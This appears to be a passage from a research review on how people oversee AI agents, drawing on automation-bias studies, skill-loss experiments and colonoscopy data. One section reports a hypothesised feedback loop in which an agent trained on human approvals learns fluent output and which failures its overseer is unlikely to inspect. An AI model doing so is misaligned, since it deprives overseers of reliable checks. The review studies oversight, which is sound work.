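Pilots and plant operators have instruments that stay in the same place whether or not the automation is right, but a person overseeing an agent has no fixed display. The organiser sees the pages the agent opened and the prices it reported, and has to decide what else to look for. Bainbridge suggested wiring displays of the most important plant data directly to the process, so that operators would still have them if the computer failed. The nearest equivalent for a hotel booking would be a confirmation that the hotel sends directly to the organiser.

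Open-ended output makes it harder to say what a correct result would look like. A plant operator can compare pressure with a target range. An organiser can check a list of hotel prices in a similar way, but not a 20-page report on where to hold next year's conference. The most serious error in that report might be the omission of a city that the agent never considered.

Unlike a faulty gauge, an agent can also write a fluent explanation that gives people reasons to believe its error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. They also describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An explanation can help an overseer find a mistake in the agent's reasoning, but if the agent has read the wrong price, its explanation will be just as fluent.

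An agent's reliability is also harder to learn than that of the aids used in experiments. Experimenters usually fixed how often an aid was right, so participants had at least some chance of adjusting to it. An agent may be excellent at comparing hotels and poor at checking visa rules, and its next version may have different weaknesses. Even experts can fail to notice poor overall accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis prediction model that scored only 0.63 in an independent test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors can see when a prediction contradicts a patient's condition, but routine use of the model had not revealed how poor it was overall.

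Finally, many overseers can't do the task by hand. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT report, describes generative AI tools meant to let people work in new fields as if they had more experience, while their job shifts towards supervision. These people then have to check work they might not have been able to produce. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are uncertain. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

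### Verdicts on the main findings

| Finding | Original conditions | What differs with agents | Direct evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accurate readings nearby, often little time | Contrary evidence may require a separate search | Randomised trial of altered medical advice; experiments with search tools | Supported |
| Less monitoring after repeated success | Several tasks at once, fairly steady reliability | Reliability varies by task and model | Usage records, interviews and a small programming comparison | Plausible |
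| Loss of situation awareness | A simulated system with a known state | Less clear what the overseer needs to know | Mostly users' own accounts | Plausible |
| Loss of skill | People who could do the task by hand | Some overseers never learned it | Short experiments and conflicting clinical studies | Plausible |
| Greater cost of automating action selection | Aids that stopped at different stages | Agents often cover all four stages | No clean comparison of stages | Untested |
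| Benefit of visible raw data | Instruments independent of the aid | The record may come from the agent | Experiments on search and approval | Supported for independent records |

**Automation bias.** The Pakistani trial is the closest match to the original experiments, because the physicians had the case descriptions in front of them and false advice still lowered their scores. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people's accuracy on logic puzzles similarly rose and fell with the quality of the AI's answers. These experiments tested advice, so they are less direct evidence about agents that act.

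However, people do not adopt everything a model tells them. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that compared doctors with and without a language model. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors would have done much better if they had followed it consistently. People therefore still tend towards automation bias with agents, but we cannot infer the size of that bias from its size in a cockpit simulator.

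**Less monitoring after repeated success.** One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Their experiment also suggested that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. In Anthropic's usage data, though, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so they may have changed how they monitored it rather than stopped monitoring.

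Checking a reliable agent less often can also be sensible. It becomes complacency when people check less than the risk warrants, and neither usage records nor interviews show how much checking that is. Agents add a further danger, because after ten good hotel bookings the organiser may also trust the agent with visa rules, where its record is unknown.

**Loss of situation awareness.** Researchers can pause a plant simulation and ask participants about pressure or flow. For a hotel booking, they might ask which websites the agent has searched and whether its prices include tax. The agent experiments mostly measured what people approved, edited or fixed, so the results don't show whether someone who failed to correct a missing tax knew it was missing. The clearest sign of lost awareness is that most of the people watching Operator had to guess at its reasons.

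**Harm from automating action selection.** A direct test would give two groups the same wrong price for the Park. One group's agent would only compare hotels, while the other's would also choose one. The agent experiments did not make that comparison, and the original evidence that harm rises sharply once automation also makes the choice is thin. It would be premature to assume that leaving the final choice to a person protects against an agent's mistakes.

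**Visible raw data.** Hossain and colleagues showed people an independently recorded history, which helped them reject violations. A checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew from the agent's own account did not help people catch more wrong answers. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the results fit the theory that the source of the evidence matters.

### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to oversee them?

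Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate work look for evidence and exercise judgement less often. Their skills decline, they scrutinise the agent less closely, and they approve more of its mistakes. If developers use those approvals to train the next model, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that people approve even more readily. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect.

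Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't measured it. Their evidence for the first part includes users' own reports and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone finds errors, and an essay writer isn't overseeing an agent, so neither kind of evidence tests the whole argument.

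*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a skilling effect as the difference between how well people decide unaided after a period of assistance and how well they would have decided if they had never received it. A negative effect means they lost skill or failed to gain skill they otherwise would have gained. Comparing people only with their own past performance can miss the second possibility, because a beginner might improve with AI but would have improved more without it.

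Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compared people who had used an AI assistant with people who had worked alone, in randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 73 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

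That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

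In the second experiment, 61 per cent of AI users said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may have other causes. It is still consistent with *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment in which later unaided performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked for help.

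Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot could hardly have erased a skill that people learned at school. The AI users had missed some practice and may also have become less willing to work through a problem. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so they had little reason to persist. Solving a fraction problem is also a different task from noticing that an agent has solved one wrongly.

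### Conflicting evidence from colonoscopy

Studies of colonoscopy cover longer periods and test something closer to oversight. AI software highlights possible polyps on the screen, and a doctor who can find polyps unaided can also notice those the software misses. The doctor's unaided detection rate therefore measures the skill needed to catch an error in information acquisition.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four centres in Poland. After they introduced the software, the share of unaided procedures in which experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Zhou (2025), in a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, classifies the study as retrospective and observational. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection,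 only 19 doctors took part, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 procedures that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after using AI software. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

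| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different types of growth and the Norwegian study had only six experienced doctors.

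The study by Pedersen and colleagues is weaker evidence about beginners. It had no group that never used AI, so the inexperienced doctors might have improved more without AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave lasting skill loss plausible but unproven.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users through three surveys and interpreted changes in their confidence as an erosion of skill. But confidence is a poor measure of skill, as the programmers who confidently submitted defective code show.

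None of this research isolates the effect of overseeing an agent. The programmers' improvement during their session even hints at the opposite effect, and how often they used agents in their own work had no clear relationship with how many defects they fixed. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge through practice and feedback, so overseers who learn which of their approvals were wrong might improve with experience. Those who never find out, as is usually the case when an early-stage error goes undetected, would not have that opportunity.

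Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. They also propose that people record their own view before seeing the agent's. An organiser who first wrote down three likely hotels might notice that the Canal was missing from the agent's list.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy operators' trust in it. In the process-control experiments, an early failure made students more careful without permanently damaging their trust, which gives some support to planting errors.

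### Better agents and automatic checkers

A more reliable agent can reduce harm even if it makes its overseer worse. Suppose an agent errs in 10 per cent of tasks and the overseer catches 60 per cent of those errors, leaving uncorrected errors in 4 per cent of tasks. A better agent errs in only 1 per cent of tasks, but the overseer is now out of practice and catches just 10 per cent of the errors, leaving uncorrected errors in 0.9 per cent of tasks. The better agent would cause more harm overall only if each missed error became more than about 4.4 times as harmful. These numbers are invented, but missed errors could become more harmful if people responded to a better agent by trusting it with larger payments or medical decisions.

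Mitchell and colleagues reply to a stronger version of this argument, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They think the necessary advances have yet to be demonstrated, and they expect flexible systems to keep failing in some situations, partly because different users want different things. They also doubt that people will simply adapt, as they did to search engines, because following an agent through a long plan is harder than judging a page of results. Even if both replies are correct, far fewer errors could still reach the overseer.

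Automatic checkers could also take over the monitoring that people do badly. Bainbridge thought this was unavoidable for rare faults, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. For example, software can repeatedly check that the dates on a booking match the request without getting tired. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, blocking suspicious actions prevented most violations without a human reviewer.

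Someone still has to notice when the checker is wrong, and a checker that reads the same undated price list as the agent will repeat the agent's error. To catch that error, the checker would need a separate source, such as a current quotation from the hotel.
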